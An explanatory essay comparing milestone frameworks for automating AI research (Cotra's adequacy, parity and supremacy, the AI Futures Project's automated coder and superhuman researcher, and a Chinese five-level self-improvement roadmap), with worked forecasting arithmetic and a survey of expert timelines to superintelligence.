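Under Cotra's test, AI research counts as fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent.

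Cotra calls the 25 per cent figure "pretty arbitrary" and has since described three finer milestones on the weblog Planned Obsolescence:

- *Adequacy:* AI can make some progress with no people at all, however slowly.
- *Parity:* removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people.
- *Supremacy:* removing the people would speed progress up.

Even adequacy would be unprecedented. In farming, for example, losing all the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90 per cent, but losing all the farmers would cut them by 100 per cent. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines make each other more productive.

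Here is an invented lab that makes 100 units of progress a year when people and AI work together.

| Stage | Progress without AI | Progress without people |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 60 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 50 | 2 |
| Parity | 30 | 35 |
| Full automation (the 25 per cent test) | 20 | 80 |
| Supremacy | 5 | 105 |

Parity can come long before full automation. In the third row, the lab achieves only about a third as much with AI alone as it does with both AI and people, but it achieves even less with people alone.

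Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached adequacy at AI research, because agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks. But tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might possibly advance the field over several years. Nobody is likely to know when AI reaches this milestone, because no lab would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The last gap is the shortest because, at parity, a lab would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

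The same three milestones apply to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Supremacy in AI production would require such a range of physical skills that AI would also beat people at practically any physical task with a measurable outcome. An earlier milestone is a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, which Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considered plausible within five to ten years.

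### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project is the group of forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its current sequence has four main milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first, and the definitions of the next two draw on both that update and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

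- *Automated coder:* the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI researcher:* a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):* AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.
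- *Superintelligence:* AI greatly exceeds those experts.

The first two milestones are close to what Cotra calls parity. An automated coder has reached parity with the strongest possible human team in coding, and a superhuman AI researcher has reached it in research as a whole. People can still be useful under both definitions, so a lab with a superhuman AI researcher might make faster progress if it kept its human staff.

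According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a superhuman AI researcher has to handle all the coding on a frontier project and match a top human team's judgment in choosing directions, designing experiments and interpreting results. It therefore differs from an automated coder mainly in research judgment, or "taste". *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) models the same order, with AI automating coding and then research taste before an intelligence explosion.

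The group's original first milestone, the "superhuman coder", was stricter. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) required it to be efficient enough that the company could run 30 times as many agents as it had human research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. An automated coder only has to be worth more to the company than its engineers, so forecasts for the two milestones aren't directly comparable.

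### Five levels of control

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they see self-improvement as a possible answer to the rising cost of developing models. Their five levels, as The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises them, describe which decisions the AI makes:

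1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what the model learns next.
4. AI decides how the model adapts after deployment.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself.

Suppose a model is bad at geometry. At Level 1, people notice this and write a training plan, which the AI runs. At Level 2, the AI finds the weakness and chooses the remedy. At Level 5, it might decide that its method for finding weaknesses is inefficient and replace that method.

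The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. About three quarters belong to Levels 1 and 2, and 29 papers (5.9 per cent) are already at Level 5. A Level 5 system need not be close to superintelligence, because a small program can redesign its own method of improvement and gain little from it. The researchers say sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an open problem.

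People can also keep a great deal of control at Level 5. They may still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to computing power and veto releases.

### How the three sequences line up

| What AI has to do | Cotra | AI Futures Project | Chinese roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out improvements that people designed | Before adequacy | Before automated coder | Level 1 |
| Be worth more than the software engineers | No milestone | Automated coder | No level |
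| Keep research going alone, however slowly | Research adequacy | No milestone | No level |
| Decide what to improve and what to learn | Needed for adequacy | Part of superhuman AI researcher | Levels 2 to 4 |
| Achieve more than people working without AI | Research parity | Superhuman AI researcher, against the world's best team | No level |
| Redesign the improvement process | No milestone | No separate milestone | Level 5 |
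| Do research better without people's help | Research supremacy | No milestone | No level |
| Match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | No milestone | TED-AI | No level |
| Make and run its own hardware | AI production adequacy | No milestone | No level |

The sequences differ in order as well as coverage. The AI Futures Project puts excellent coding before independent research, whereas AI can reach research adequacy while writing bad code, as long as it writes enough of it. AI could therefore reach research adequacy before any company would give up its engineers.

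Research taste may also lag coding by less than the AI Futures sequence suggests. In August, Brendan Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The shadow evaluations found much poorer judgment on open-ended questions, so the P-Zero results are only weak evidence that AI will reach the taste and coding milestones together.

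The Chinese roadmap differs most from the other two because its levels measure control, which doesn't have to increase with ability. A superhuman AI researcher could work at Level 1 if its company insisted on designing every upgrade, and one of the 29 Level 5 systems could be much worse at coding than a human engineer. The levels are useful for deciding which permissions to worry about, but they are a poor measure of how close AI is to superintelligence.

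Cotra and the AI Futures Project also measure breadth differently in their later milestones. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to master law and medicine but not necessarily be able to build a chip factory. Cotra's sequence goes from AI research to AI production because she expects AI that is good enough at research to produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need.

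### What determines the time between milestones

The time between two milestones depends on how much AI has to improve and how fast it is improving. In the AI Futures model, both depend heavily on research taste once AI can do the coding. Better taste brings the next milestone closer and speeds up research.

The AI Futures Project says the biggest source of disagreement about what follows a superhuman AI researcher is how quickly AI's research taste improves. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of this rate was 3 in the model's units, compared with 2.69 for Halstead and 2.3 for Eli Lifland. All three estimated that a top researcher's taste is around four times as valuable as a median researcher's.

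Until August, the forecasting model left out the time a lab needs to train a new AI model with its improved algorithms. Adding it made very fast progress less likely. Halstead also allowed for unknown steps that have to happen one after another, with a 25 per cent chance that going from automated coder to TED-AI takes at least six months. The model also leaves out AI's possible contribution to designing and making chips, which could speed up progress, so Halstead limited how long this transition could last in some simulations.

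People can agree about one milestone and disagree about how long the next will take to follow. After some reconsideration, one commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did and TED-AI later, which implies a longer gap between the two.

#### Why definitions move the dates

Cotra notes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. A simple model from the August update shows how. It starts from coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means no help. If the remainder doubles every D months, the wait is

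months = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

where u is the uplift now and U is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for D. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
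| Automated coder means an uplift of 10 | 16 months | December 2027 |
| Automated coder means an uplift of 100 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Remainder doubles every 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

Choosing 100 instead of 10 delays the milestone by nearly a year and a half without any disagreement about how AI is progressing.

The phrase "virtually all tasks" can conceal a larger difference. If one forecaster means 90 per cent of tasks and another means 99.9 per cent, their dates could be about two years apart. This assumes that each doubling of AI's time horizon halves the share of tasks it can't do, and that a doubling takes 3.6 months. Going from 90 to 99.9 per cent cuts the remaining share a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings.

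Time horizons have a similar problem, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered this requirement from three years of human work to one. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by almost six months. His median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update, so part of the shift came from a new view of what the job requires. The group now prefers coding uplift, partly because it is clearer what uplift would correspond to an automated coder.

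### The forecasts of November 2026

In August 2026, Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of the three but gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues announced on 10 November that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

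These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the dates don't apply if governments or companies choose one. The forecasters want a slowdown because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

They estimate from METR's figures that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Their reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario places that speed-up around April 2027, five months later than it seems to have happened. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of reaching it by November was less than 4 per cent.

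They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
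| Use the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which is one reason the full model gives an earlier date. If the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the full model's date moves later, because typical simulations that reach 1.7 by November are growing faster than that.

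Nearly all the methods rely on recent data about Anthropic, including its staff's reports and its own ratings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 1.7 speed-up also depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. With METR's lower estimate for all developers, 1.4 times the old pace, the same 80 per cent would imply a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. When a measurement is this uncertain and had only a 4 per cent chance under the model, it makes sense both to revise the model and to suspect that the measurement is too high. The February estimate treats 1.7 as known, so it ignores the second possibility.

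AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the forecasters' overall views draw on intuition as well as the model, and that a model's main benefit is to combine considerations that are hard to weigh informally.

The recent record of forecasts is a reason not to dismiss early dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. *AI 2027* was also somewhat too fast, as its creators estimated in August that actual progress was at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it predicted. But AI had done little to speed up most of this progress, so the record is weak evidence about what happens after AI takes over research.

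### Whether the upper milestones follow quickly

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025) estimated that getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about a year, with wide error margins, even if training compute didn't grow. In November 2026, Cotra reached a similar figure, starting from the point where researchers can already do a year's work in a month. Better models should speed those researchers up further, and they will then produce still better models. If the acceleration keeps compounding in this way, it implies superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation.

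The assumption that progress keeps accelerating does most of the work. The next table starts from a pace of twice the historical rate and compares a lab that stays there with one whose pace doubles again every four months. (The four months are an invented figure, not Cotra's.)

| Distance to superintelligence, in years of progress at the old pace | Time if the pace stays doubled | Time if it keeps doubling |
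|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 years | 9 months |
| 8 | 4 years | 13 months |
| 16 | 8 years | 17 months |

Raising the estimated distance to superintelligence from 4 to 16 years of progress at the old pace adds only about seven months to a forecast if progress compounds, but six years if it doesn't. This is one reason the definitions of the upper milestones matter much more to people who doubt an intelligence explosion.

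Whether progress compounds depends on the elasticity condition, and a shortage of experimental compute could stop it from compounding. The AI Futures Project also reports that superintelligence arrives in around a year in a simple model of Tom Davidson's, but the model assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion. Davidson thinks this may or may not be true. Genewein and colleagues say an explosive transition is possible, particularly if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously over a wide range of abilities. They point out that the improvements could come from better code, designs or data, or from agents that specialise and divide up the work.

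Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects friction to prevent an intelligence explosion. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he accepts that extrapolating from how labs currently make decisions naturally leads to one. But *AI 2027* depends on very strong coding agents becoming research agents that understand experiments better. Lambert later coined the term "lossy self-improvement" for a process in which models become central to building models but friction uses up much of the gain.

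In the toy series with a ratio of 1.2, losing 30 per cent of every gain to failed experiments, duplicated work and waiting for chips would cut the ratio to 0.84. The gains would then shrink toward zero, but their total would still be more than six times the first improvement. METR's finding suggests that losses at Anthropic have not prevented a large speed-up so far, but it doesn't show what the ratio is.

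Ege Erdil also expects a longer wait, giving a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil still gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. "Full automation" could mean anything from Cotra's 25 per cent test to the automation of all work, so some of the gap between 2027 and 2040 may reflect different definitions rather than disagreement about AI research.

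Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster question whether labs should aim for the upper milestones in this form. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they argue for building AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to running experiments. They consider this safer and more achievable in the near term than AI that improves itself without human collaborators.

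In Cotra's terms, a lab that followed this advice could make AI increasingly valuable to its researchers without trying to reach adequacy. This approach would be easiest to sustain before parity, when a lab would lose most of its progress if it removed people. At supremacy, every person in the loop slows the lab down, so the argument that collaboration is more productive would no longer hold. Keeping people involved would then mean giving up speed for safety, which some competing labs might not accept.

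#### What 25 researchers expected

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, at universities and at leading companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that agents would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers of AI.

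Their predictions diverged after that point. They accepted that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, outsiders might not learn of a milestone for months, because the system that reached it would not be public.

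The study interviewed only 25 people, so it can show which views exist among prominent researchers but not how common those views are in the field. The difference between company and university researchers is hard to interpret. Company staff see unreleased models and internal data, but people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join these companies, and their employers benefit if investors expect it too. The interviews took place just before the acceleration that METR dates to October 2025, so the same people might answer quite differently now.
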